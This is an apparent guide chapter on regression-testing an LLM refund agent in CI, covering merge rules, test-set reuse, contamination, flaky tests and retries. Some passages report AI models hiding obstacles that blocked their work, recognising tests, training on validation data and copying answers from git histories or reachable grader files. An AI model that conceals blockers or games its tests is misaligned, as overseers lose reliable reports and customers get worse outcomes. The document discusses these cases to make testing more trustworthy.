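The shop can keep the number of blocking checks small by deciding beforehand what each measure is for. Ordinary merges could depend on the share of correct refunds, compared using a paired test on all 200 tasks. A single case of paying a customer who failed the identity check would block a merge without a statistical test. Developers would look at tone, length and results for each type of order, but would not block a change over a dip in one of them. If a dip looks worrying, they can run new trials of that measure. One new test at the 5% level needs no correction for the 20 checks that prompted it, as long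 as it uses only the new trials.

### When most scores hold and a few get worse

A team cannot decide from average scores alone whether to merge a new version that is better in some ways and worse in others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that these two models, released in November 2026, scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behaviour, which it calls "Blocker Deception".

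OpenAI released the models anyway. It added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. After finding that the models had become easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, it also adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

A rule based on the average score would probably have missed the omissions. If two tests out of 20 fall by ten points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by one point. The same fault would be serious in the refund agent, which might close a ticket without telling the customer that the payment service had rejected the refund. Most conversations don't involve a rejected refund, so the overall pass rate would hardly change, but every affected customer would wait for money that is not coming. The shop would benefit from testing this case separately and requiring the agent to report the problem.

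Adding an instruction to fix the fault, as OpenAI did in Codex, is itself a prompt edit. It can affect other tasks, so the shop would have to rerun the whole suite with the instruction included. The fix also protects only products that include it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, objects to treating unchanged scores as reassuring. He considered the earlier model badly aligned already, so being no worse was a low standard. He also expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve, so an equal score means losing ground. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which supports part of this concern. If a new version behaves better in tests than in use, and by a wider margin than the old version did, comparing their test scores overrates the new version.

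Any merge rule based on comparison can let through a fault that the old version already had. If the refund agent has always refused refunds for damaged goods after 14 days instead of 30, a new version that does the same is no worse, so it gets merged. The shop therefore also needs to set a minimum standard for the behaviour it cares about most.

### Which mistake costs more

Suppose that of every 100 prompt edits the shop tests, 90 are harmless and 10 lower the pass rate by five points. For each edit, it runs the same 200 tasks on both versions, and 9% of them pass on one version and fail on the other. Each rule that compares versions then sets a limit on how far the observed pass rate may fall, and the rules differ only in that limit.

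| Rule | Blocks if the observed fall exceeds | Harmless edits blocked, of 90 | Harmful edits merged, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a fall significant at 5% | 3.5 points | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Block a fall significant at 20% | 1.8 points | 18 | 0.6 |
| Merge only if shown to be less than 5 points worse | 1.5 points | 21 | 0.5 |

Moving from the 5% level to the 20% level blocks 13.5 more harmless edits and about 1.7 more harmful ones. That is worthwhile if missing a regression is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

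A false alarm might cost two hours of a developer's time, or $150. If the agent handles 2,000 refund conversations a week and the shop takes a week to notice a five-point fall, about 100 customers get a wrong outcome. At $20 each, the missed regression costs $2,000, about 13 times as much as the false alarm, so the 20% level is cheaper. If the agent handled only 200 conversations a week, the missed regression would cost $200 and the 5% level would be better. The usual 5% level is a convention from scientific publishing and has no particular justification for refunds.

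The shop can also ease this dilemma by paying to run more tasks. With 800 tasks instead of 200, the 5% rule would catch practically every five-point fall and still block only four or five harmless edits in 90.

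## What happens when the same tests are used again and again

A unit test that checks whether 2 × 3 gives 6 is as useful on its ten-thousandth run as on its first, because developers use it only to learn about that one input. The shop's 200 refund tasks, however, are a sample meant to indicate how the agent will treat thousands of customers who are not in the suite. That works only as long as nobody has used the sample to choose the agent. Using it that way leads to adaptive overfitting, in which the agent fits these 200 tasks a little better each time a developer chooses a prompt based on the results, whether or not it has improved for anyone else.

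### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of the refund agent's prompt, each with a true pass rate of 85%. The developer runs 200 independent trials of each version and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest of the 20 averages about 89.6%. With new customers, the chosen prompt still succeeds 85% of the time. The highest score would average about 88% with five versions and 91% with 100.

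The same thing happens if the developer tries one edit a day and keeps each edit that raises the score. Over the months the score climbs, but customers notice no difference.

Retrying also weakens a merge rule. In the earlier example with 200 tasks, a rule that blocks an edit when the measured drop in pass rate is significant at the 5% level still let through 24% of edits that lower the pass rate by five points. If a developer rewords a blocked edit and resubmits it up to three times, one of the four versions gets through 67% of the time (1 − 0.76⁴), assuming that every version is equally harmful and the results are independent.

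Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, looked for this "winner's curse" in real prompt tuning. They used two automatic tuners to search for good prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. Scored on the same questions used to select it, the best prompt was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Part of that gap is a real improvement, because the reference describes a rule that picks among the shortlisted prompts almost at random, and the best prompt should beat that. A fairer comparison is with prompts chosen on half of the questions and scored on the other half. Those scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's, so the winner's curse probably inflated the score by a little under one point here. That is small, but many prompt edits have effects no larger.

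### How many results one test set can support

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, designed a CI system around this problem. It tests classifiers, which give each example one label from a fixed list. The team writes its merge rule in terms of three quantities:

- n, the accuracy of the new model
- o, the accuracy of the old model
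- d, the share of examples on which the two models' predictions differ

For example, a team can require n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01 and d < 0.1 ± 0.01. The new model must then beat the old one's accuracy by more than two points and change fewer than 10% of its predictions, and the system must measure both to within one point. If a measurement is too close to the limit to decide, the result is "unknown", and the team chooses in advance whether that counts as a pass or a fail. The team also states how reliable the verdicts must be and how many models it plans to test. The system uses this to calculate how many labelled examples the team must supply.

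For a condition on a single accuracy, such as n > 0.8, the number is

N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the tolerance and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often the average of N independent results can be far from its true value. With a reliability of 0.9999 (δ = 0.0001) and a tolerance of five points, one model needs 1,843 examples.

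If the team tests 32 models, any of the 32 measurements could go wrong, so each is allowed only 1/32 of the total failure probability δ. This raises the required number of test examples to 2,536, provided the developers don't see the results. The system can hide the results from them by accepting every commit and sending the verdicts to somebody else.

If developers do see each verdict, the next model depends on it. Renggli and colleagues treat the developer as a fixed rule that always responds to the same history of results with the same next model. There is one possible first model. The second depends on whether the first passed, so there are two possibilities, then four for the third, and so on up to 2³¹ for the 32nd. Altogether, the developer might submit any of 2³² − 1 models, about 4.3 billion. The test set has to be reliable for all of them, because nobody knows beforehand which ones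 the developer will build. Renggli and colleagues therefore divide δ by 2³²:

N = (32 ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

| Use of the test set | Examples at 5 points' tolerance | Examples at 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1,843 | 46,052 |
| 32 models, verdicts hidden | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| 32 models, verdicts visible | 6,279 | About 157,000 |
| 32 models, a new test set for each | About 81,000 | About 2 million |

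The number of histories is enormous, but the formula uses its logarithm, so each additional visible verdict requires only 139 more examples at a tolerance of five percentage points. Reusing the set takes far fewer examples than replacing it every time.

When the planned number of verdicts runs out, a "new testset alarm" signals that the team needs to supply new examples, and the developers may use the old ones to build models. The alarm is triggered by the number of uses, not by measured overfitting, so it goes off when the guarantee has expired even if the old set would still give accurate results.

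As a compromise, developers can see every verdict, but the first pass triggers the alarm. While the set remains in use, every verdict has therefore been a fail. Only one history of verdicts is possible, so the team needs no more examples than if the verdicts were hidden. This suits conditions that models rarely meet, such as a ten-point improvement.

### Comparing models that mostly agree

Conditions on improvement require roughly four times as many examples, because to measure n − o to within one point, the system measures n and o separately to within half a point each. With 32 visible verdicts, such a condition requires 641,684 examples.

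Limiting d reduces this requirement. If the models differ on at most 10% of the examples, the other 90% cannot contribute to the difference in accuracy, so the difference varies much less by chance. With this limit, a sharper inequality lowers the requirement to about 67,000. A paired test is more sensitive than a comparison of totals for the same reason.

The team doesn't have to label all 67,000 either. When both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the label doesn't affect n − o. Renggli and colleagues calculate that labelling only the disagreements takes 2,188 labels per commit, or about three hours at five seconds each. However, their formula leaves out the allowance for 32 visible verdicts. Including it gives about 6,800 labels, or more than nine hours' work, although labels from earlier commits can be reused.

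They demonstrated the system on eight successive models from a team in SemEval-2019, a language-processing competition. The models classified the emotion in a message as happy, sad, angry or other, and the test set had 5,509 items. The rule required each new model to beat the previous one by two points. Without a limit on d, the share of items on which successive models differ, seven comparisons with hidden verdicts would have needed 44,268 items. Because d was no more than 10%, 5,509 items were enough for a tolerance of two points at a reliability of 0.998. With visible verdicts, the best achievable tolerance was 2.2 points.

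All versions of the rule ended with the seventh model in use rather than the eighth, which matched how the models' test accuracy changed. But this was a replay of a finished competition whose developers had received no feedback from the test set. It shows that the calculations are usable with a realistic number of items, but doesn't show whether they protect against developers who adapt to the verdicts.

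### What carries over to the refund agent

The shop can regularly count how often results have influenced its developers, but the guarantees are of little use to it. With 200 tasks, 32 visible verdicts and a reliability of 95%, the formula guarantees only that each measured pass rate is within 25 points of the true one. Renggli and colleagues expected teams to label 30,000 to 60,000 examples a month at two seconds each. A refund task takes longer than that to write because it needs a database, a customer and a reference solution.

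The quantity d also needs a new definition. Two classifiers' labels either match or differ, but the refund agent words almost every reply differently, so comparing the text literally would put d close to 100%, even between two runs of the same version. The shop can instead compare decisions, counting a change when the payment or the ticket's final status differs. As in Kaplan's null test, it should first measure d between two runs of the old version. If rerunning the old prompt changes 5% of decisions, an edit that changes 6% has done little.

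Comparing decisions saves some grading. If both versions paid a customer the same amount, we can compare them without working out whether that amount was right. The explanations still need grading, because one may be clear and the other misleading.

The calculation also assumes that developers learn only pass or fail from the test set. But the shop's developers read failed transcripts, and they learn far more than that from each one. If the agent refused a customer with crackling headphones, a developer can add "crackling counts as damage" to the prompt. This fixes the task, but the agent may still refuse a customer whose speaker buzzes.

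Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, manage overfitting by separating two sets of examples. Developers can study every error on the validation set but never see the test set. After each new model, the system reports roughly how far apart its scores on the two sets are. A wide gap means the developers have overfitted the validation set and need a new one. Each report also reveals a little about the test set, so the system tracks when the test set needs replacing too.

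### Revealing less about each result

Another approach is to make each answer less informative. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a method like this for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder compares each entry with the team's best score so far. If the entry is better by a set margin, the team sees its new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it sees its previous best score. This hides small lucky gains, so teams can't build on them.

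The number of possible histories stays small because a score can rise by the margin only a limited number of times. Going from 100 to 10,000 entries can multiply the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard by ten, but it raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a related method called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to a training set but can query a holdout set only through the algorithm. If the two sets give nearly the same answer, the algorithm returns the training set's answer, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If the answers differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout's answer with random noise added and deducts from a budget. The algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out.

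The Ladder would help the shop choose among many prompts, but it can't serve as a regression test because it gives the same response whether an entry is ten points worse than the best so far or equally good. Thresholdout is better suited to that. The shop could show developers the score on the tasks they are allowed to read, and mention the hidden tasks only when the two scores differ by more than, say, six points.

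### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

These bounds describe the worst case. In practice, researchers have reused test sets for years with surprisingly little damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that had guided research for almost a decade, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

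Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning on the old test set was an unlikely cause of the drop. If tuning had caused it, newer models should have lost the most accuracy, since they came after more rounds of tuning. Instead, they lost less. AlexNet, an early model, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. For CI, this favours comparing versions over relying on an absolute pass rate.

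Bertran, Roth and Wu ran a more recent test with AI agents in place of human researchers (*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, 2026). Agents based on Claude Opus developed models on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred attempts, and saw only a score after each attempt. These scores stayed close to the models' scores on data the agents had never queried. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best did just as well.

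Bertran and colleagues think reusing tests does little harm because good strategies are simple. They had a fresh agent, without access to the scores, rebuild each model from a description of at most 32 tokens. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original or beat it. A description that short can't record the quirks of thousands of test examples. They also cite an earlier argument by Mania and colleagues that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a high score by luck is less likely than it would be among the same number of unrelated models.

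But when the agents could read the validation data and were told to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs", the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This was often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy, in some cases by using small or mislabelled datasets, so the result doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

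For the shop, access to the tasks is therefore a bigger worry than the number of runs. A coding agent that can open the suite while improving the refund agent's prompt could copy the answers into the prompt. Luck can also affect the shop's scores more than it affected those in the study. The study's datasets had at least 5,000 validation examples, enough to keep the standard error of an accuracy score below about 0.7 percentage points. With the shop's 200 tasks and a pass rate of 85%, the standard error is 2.5 points.

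### Benchmarks that leaked

Test answers can also reach a model through its training data, which is called contamination. Hiding scores from developers doesn't prevent it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on a benchmark it had published 18 months earlier. The benchmark consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, each with tests that the agent doesn't see. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some of the bugs.

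The benchmark also had faulty tests, and the two problems made each other worse. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model did not solve reliably, and 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious faults. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, which an agent could get right only by luck or memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included, from memory, both the name of an unmentioned setting and the software release that introduced it.

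OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. Few product teams have the resources for 1,430 expert reviews, but OpenAI notes that AI agents now make the first pass much easier.

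These cases don't contradict Recht and colleagues, because image classifiers in 2019 did not learn from text scraped from the web, where solutions to coding tasks are posted. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

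The shop's private tasks are less exposed, but the shop can contaminate them itself. Many of them come from old support tickets. If the shop later trains a model on those tickets, or lets the agent search them for similar cases, the agent may see the ticket behind a task, including the manager's decision. The shop should record which ticket each task came from and keep those tickets out of the training data and the agent's search results.

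### Agents that find answers in the test environment

An agent can also find answers during the test. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history (the log of changes to the code) from previous trials. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

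Classical testers clean up between tests mainly to stop one test from breaking another. Unlike ordinary programs, agents may search their surroundings for the answer, so data left over from earlier trials can also produce undeserved passes. Resetting the payments database is not enough if the refund agent can still read the note "damage confirmed, refund approved" on the ticket, or if it keeps a memory of earlier conversations. One simple check is to compare the first trial of each task with the later ones. If later trials succeed clearly more often, something is probably carrying over.

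### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, reports signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if it does, new tasks won't help, because they can still look like tests.

The refund agent's suite contains many clues that it is a test. The clock always shows the same date, order numbers run from 1001 to 1200, and the simulated customer writes in complete paragraphs. The shop can remove many of these clues by copying the format of real orders and keeping customers' own spelling. It can also rerun a random sample of recent live tickets in the test environment and have the managers grade both sets of conversations blind. If the agent does much better in the test environment, the suite's results overstate how well it treats customers.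 The agent may be recognising the test, or the simulated customer may just be easier to deal with than the real one. Reading the transcripts may help to show which.

This matters most for behaviour that a model might adjust when it detects a test, such as paying an impostor or hiding a failed refund. A model that miscalculates the 30-day limit will probably do so whether or not it detects a test.

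### Holding back and replacing tasks

The shop can protect its suite by randomly splitting 400 tasks into two halves. Developers use the open half every day and read its transcripts. Someone outside the development team runs the closed half before major releases and reports only whether the agent passed. Suppose the agent passes 94% of open tasks and 88% of closed ones. With 200 tasks in each half, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the developers have probably overfitted to the open half. A three-point gap would be weak evidence of overfitting.

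Splitting the tasks in half makes comparisons less precise. If 9% of results flip between versions, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 percentage points on 200 tasks and 1.5 on all 400. Someone other than the developers also needs to read the closed half's transcripts, because otherwise a grader that wrongly rejects good answers would go unnoticed. Once a developer has read a closed transcript, that task belongs in the open half.

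Closed tasks gradually become less useful as tests, so the shop has to replace them. If it moves 50 into the open half each quarter, and each new task takes an hour to write and check, replacing them takes 50 hours. The new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the shop can't compare a score from March directly with one from June. It has to run the old version of the agent on the new tasks as well. OpenAI describes tasks that experts write privately as "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

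Recent conversations are a cheaper source, and they reflect what customers are asking now. The model can't have memorised them, because they took place after its training data ends. The shop should pick them at random from all conversations, not only from complaints. It also has to remove personal details and have a manager decide the right outcome of each case.

Some tasks should never rotate out. If the agent once paid $4,127 for a pair of headphones, the shop wants to check on every merge that it doesn't do so again. Like a unit test, such a task stays useful however often it runs, because it checks one specific case. The shop can leave it out of any pass rate meant to describe customers in general.

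## Running the suite: triggers, cost and the handling of failures

Suppose the shop's developers merge 40 changes a week. Thirty touch only ordinary code, such as the page that lists a customer's past orders. The other ten edit the refund agent's prompt, its tools, its model settings or the policy documents it reads. Running every task many times for all 40 would waste most of the money spent on tests, so the shop has to decide which events trigger which tests.

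### What runs when

Tests that never call a model can run on every commit (each saved change to the code). The shop could arrange the rest like this:

| Trigger | What runs | Model trials |
|---|---|---|
| Every commit | Unit tests and replays of recorded conversations | None |
| A change to the prompt, tools, model settings or policy documents | The 200 open tasks, once with each version | 400 |
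| Every night | The 200 open tasks, five times, with the merged version | 1,000 |
| A major release or a new model | All 400 tasks, open and closed, five times with each version | 4,000 |

Published guidance roughly follows this pattern but differs on how much to run at each merge. Chrome for Developers recommends the most testing. In addition to the small suites at every merge and the 1,000 fixed inputs before major deployments, it recommends a "final exam" for each release candidate, using 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a large pool that nobody has tuned against. People then review a small sample of the outputs. AI Evals FAQ describes one purpose-built CI set, often of 100 or more examples, covering core features, past bugs and known edge cases. Anthropic recommends running evals for each agent change and model upgrade, though a lesson on its Claude Academy site allows for some teams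 preferring a fixed schedule.

Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) uses code-based checks in CI and leaves model graders for separate experiments. The code checks which tools the agent called and whether the reply contains certain words. In one example, a customer asks about the return policy for electronics, and the agent must consult the knowledge base and use the words "return" and "days". This check is quick, but an agent that promised 90 days instead of 30 would pass it.

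Chrome for Developers also suggests saving money by running only the evals that a change could affect. In its example, a developer who edits the code that generates colours skips the grader for toxic language. The shop can safely skip its suite when somebody edits the order-history page. But it can't pick tasks by topic after a prompt edit, because of the side effects that Commey found.

Running time, like cost, limits how often a suite can be run. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that the evaluation suite at Descript, the video-editing company, gives results on quality, cost and speed in under six hours for each model change. That is fast enough for a new model, but too slow for a developer who edits a prompt three times in a day and needs a result after each edit.

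### What a cheaper run gives up

Bhardwaj estimates that 5,000 trials, 100 for each of 50 scenarios, would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming $5 to $15 per trial. Elsewhere, the same paper gives a cost of $0.01 to $1.00 per trial, which would make the total $50 to $5,000.

A team can also run fewer trials if it only wants one verdict on the whole suite, because it can pool the results across scenarios. Bhardwaj's 100 trials per scenario are for reaching a separate verdict on each one. The next table assumes 50 tasks, an old version that passes 90% of trials, and as many trials already recorded for the old version as the team runs on the new one.

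| Trials per task | New trials | Cost at 3 cents each | Cost at $5 each | Overall fall caught 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $1.50 | $250 | 19 points |
| 3 | 150 | $4.50 | $750 | 10 points |
| 10 | 500 | $15 | $2,500 | 5 points |
| 100 | 5,000 | $150 | $25,000 | 1.5 points |

The cheaper rows in the table are less precise, and they are also worse for catching a failure in a single task. Suppose an edit breaks the agent's handling of late orders, and the pass rate on that one task drops from 90% to 40%. The overall rate falls by one point, which none of these runs would reliably detect. Checking each task separately helps only if there are enough trials. With three trials per task, the damaged task fails all three 22% of the time, while with 100 the drop is clear.

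The nightly run recovers some of this, but only after a delay, during which customers with late orders get the worse agent. At five trials a night, the shop has 35 trials of each task after a week, enough to notice when a task passes 14 of them instead of the usual 31 or 32.

In the shop's plan, ten configuration changes and seven nightly runs add up to 11,000 trials a week, which cost $330 at three cents per trial or $55,000 at $5. If the agent handles 2,000 real conversations a week, the suite runs more than five times as many conversations as customers do. Pike, who interviewed over 100 engineers building on language models in 2024, observed that this ratio shrinks as a product gains users. At $5 per trial, the shop can't justify the plan yet, because a five-point regression that lasted a week would cost it about $2,000 on the earlier figures. It would be better off with one large run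 a month and a small suite for prompt edits.

### A published workflow for an insurer

In the Claude Academy lesson's complete example, developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on the code of an insurer's customer portal, which shows the status of claims. The agent reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. One line forbids it to log the contents of requests or responses, because they can include personal data.

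The suite tests these instructions, along with the agent's "skills" (instructions for particular jobs) and "hooks" (scripts that run automatically at set points). It runs whenever somebody proposes a change to any of them or to the evals, and at two o'clock every night. Each eval repeats a piece of work that developers have already finished. In this one, Claude must add logging so that engineers can see which claim somebody asked for and what the system returned. For each eval, the script does the following:

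1. It takes the code as it stood just before the original work, so that the job still needs doing.
2. It deletes the evals and the old agent settings from that copy, then adds the CLAUDE.md, skills and hooks under test.
3. It gives Claude the task, with permission to read files, edit them and run the project's tests.
4. It grades the result with checks that it copied to a separate folder before any agent started.

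Five checks decide the result. The project's tests must pass, the style checker must find nothing, and no line may be removed from the existing tests. A policy script looks for logged fields tagged "pii", for personally identifiable information. The last check runs the new code on a made-up claim and searches the log for the response.

Anthropic then imagines a developer shortening CLAUDE.md to fit on one page. The line about logging looks safe to delete, since a skill and a hook already keep tagged fields out of the logs. Without that line, Claude logs the whole response. The policy script still passes because none of the response's three fields has the tag. But one field, the next step for the claim, is free text, and in the made-up claim it contains a customer's name and phone number. The last check fails, the merge stops, and the reviewer can see the log entry that caused the failure.

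This is the prompt mutation described earlier, but accidental. The suite catches it because one check examines the log itself instead of relying on the tags. The lesson also warns against a setting that makes Claude Code start faster by skipping CLAUDE.md, skills and hooks, since those are the files the suite is meant to test.

One weakness that a team should fix before copying this workflow is that it runs each eval only once. If Claude logs the whole response in only half of its attempts after the line is deleted, the change has a 50% chance of passing. The nightly runs would probably catch it later, since there is an 88% chance of at least one failure in three nights.

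It also requires every eval to pass, which blocks many harmless changes when outputs vary. Anthropic notes that a suite of 20 to 50 evals may set a lower threshold. But if the insurer had accepted 48 passes out of 50, it would have merged the change in the example. A safer rule lowers the threshold for most evals but still requires a few to pass. Chrome for Developers does something similar within a single score, which any toxic output reduces to zero.

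The script installs Claude Code without naming a version, so each run gets the newest release. The machine image also changes over time. The insurer could pin the version for merges and run the newest release only at night, as an early warning.

Keeping the checks in a separate folder stops the agent from finding them by accident, but the folder is on the same machine. An agent that can write and run tests can execute any code, so it could probably find the checks if it looked for them. Running the agent in a container without access to that folder would prevent this.

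### The order of diagnosis

When a task fails, it makes sense to rule out the explanations that are easier to check before looking closely at the change that triggered the run. The environment comes first, then the grader, then the transcript, and then repeated trials of both versions.

The test environment can cause many trials to fail. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing resource settings. Under the strictest, the system killed any trial that exceeded its memory allowance, even briefly, and 5.8% of trials ended in infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the specified resources cut this to 2.1%, and removing the limits cut it to 0.5%.

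The pass rate was six points higher without resource limits than under the strictest ones, but fewer crashes explain only part of the difference. Up to three times the specified resources, scores stayed within the noise, because most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, scores rose faster than errors fell, because the extra memory made the test easier. Agents could now use memory-heavy methods, such as installing large data-science packages for a problem that a short program could solve. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

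Anthropic recommends setting two resource limits for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher one at which the system kills the trial, close enough that scores at both are about the same. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups match. A team comparing two versions of its own agent can trust smaller gaps if it runs enough trials of both on the same machines, alternating between versions. Alternating matters because Anthropic's engineers have seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model service is busier at some times than others, though they haven't measured the effect.

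The refund agent needs little memory, but its trials can still crash when the model service rejects a request or the payment stand-in times out. The shop should rerun those trials and report how many there were. Dropping them can inflate the pass rate, since the trials that crash may be the ones that were going badly. If the errors occur only with the new version, the change may have caused them, for instance because a new prompt makes the agent call its tools 40 times per conversation.

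To check the grader, the shop runs it on the task's reference solution. If the solution now fails, something is wrong with the task, the grader or the environment. If it passes, somebody reads the transcript. A failure should seem fair, as Anthropic puts it, meaning the reader can tell what the agent got wrong and why. It isn't fair to fail a reply for saying "sixty dollars" where the grader expected "$60".

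Even a real failure may be one that the old version would produce just as often. To check, the shop can run 20 new trials of the task with each version. Suppose the old version passes 19 and the new one 12. If both were equally good, a gap that large in the old version's favour would occur only about 1% of the time, so the developer should look for the cause in the edit, perhaps by undoing its changes one sentence at a time. Counts of 19 and 18 would give no sign that the edit did harm. The shop leaves the original failure out of the counts because that failure is why it picked the task.

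Diagnosis can wait if the agent pays a customer who failed the identity check, since one such payment blocks the merge anyway.

### What flaky-test research offers

Software engineers have long dealt with flaky tests, which fail for no obvious reason. In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues examined 201 changes that probably fixed such tests in 51 open-source projects, and could classify the cause in 161. In 74 of these, the test did not wait properly for something to finish. One test, for example, started a server, paused for two seconds and assumed the server was ready. Another 32 cases involved tasks running at the same time, and 19 depended on the order of the tests. Random numbers caused only four.

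These causes still apply to everything around the model. If the shop's grader reads the payments database two seconds after the agent's last message, it may miss a refund that takes three seconds. But the most important cause of variation in the refund agent is the model's random choice of words, which barely features in this research.

Even so, a good agent fails about as often as Google's software tests give flaky results. The refund agent fails 2% of its trials. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at the company gave a flaky result, and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. Google later counted about 63,000 tests with a flaky run in a single week, out of 4.2 million.

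Google handles flaky tests partly by quarantining them. A tool watches for tests that have become too flaky, stops them from blocking merges and files a bug report. Micco warns that this can easily hide a real fault. Luo and colleagues found that 24% of the flaky-test fixes they studied changed the program rather than the test, and nearly all of those repaired a real bug. Gradle, which makes a tool for building software, reviews its flaky tests every week and spends a day or two fixing them when there are too many, for example more than 1% of all tests.

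Quarantining one of the refund agent's tasks makes sense only if the harness is at fault. If the agent itself handles the task correctly 70% of the time, quarantine hides failures that customers experience. The shop can instead move the task to a suite that measures pass rates without requiring perfection. Gemini CLI's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* labels tasks as always passing, usually passing or usually failing. New tasks are not supposed to start in the first group and are promoted to it based on results from nightly runs. Thirty clean nights would be reasonable evidence for promotion, since a task with a true pass rate of 90% passes all 30 single trials only 4% of the time.

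### Why retrying until a pass misleads

The other common remedy is to rerun the test. Developers at Google can mark a test as flaky, so that it reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco calls this "hardly a perfect solution" because it encourages people to ignore flakiness and delays the discovery of real faults. For example, a broken 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to report a failure.

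Retrying a failed test and accepting a single pass is usually sound for ordinary code. Working code can fail a test by bad luck, but broken code seldom passes by good luck, so one pass is strong evidence that the code works. With a language model, a worse version can still pass often. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, it gets at least one success in three tries 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³). If its success rate falls to 50%, it fails half of its conversations but still passes the test 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

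Retries do more harm when a merge requires every task to pass. Suppose the refund agent passes each of 50 tasks 98% of the time. Allowing three tries per task cuts the chance of blocking a harmless change from 64% to almost nothing. But an edit that lowers the pass rate to 80% on every task still passes the suite 67% of the time, and one customer in five then gets the wrong outcome. This happens because retrying measures pass@3, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds, while each customer has only one conversation.

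The shop can repeat trials without this problem if it sets the number of trials in advance and counts every result. Many of the teams Pike interviewed did so, running simple checks 5 to 20 times and averaging the results. Retrying after an infrastructure error is also harmless, because the failed trial provides no evidence about the agent and discarding it removes none of the agent's failures from the score.

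### Finding the change responsible

A nightly run tests a whole day's work at once. If the shop merged eight changes on Tuesday and the score fell that night, it has to find out which change caused the drop. The usual method is bisection, in which a program tests the version halfway through the list. If that version fails, the fault is in the first half, and if it passes, in the second. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the fault among eight changes in three tests.

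This search becomes unreliable when results vary. Suppose a task used to pass 98% of the time and now passes 50%. Each time the search tests a version that contains the fault, there is a 50% chance that the task passes and the search continues in the wrong half. With one trial per step, it finds the right change only about 41% of the time. *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding* (Johnston and Nickell, 2021) notes that repeating every step helps but soon becomes expensive.

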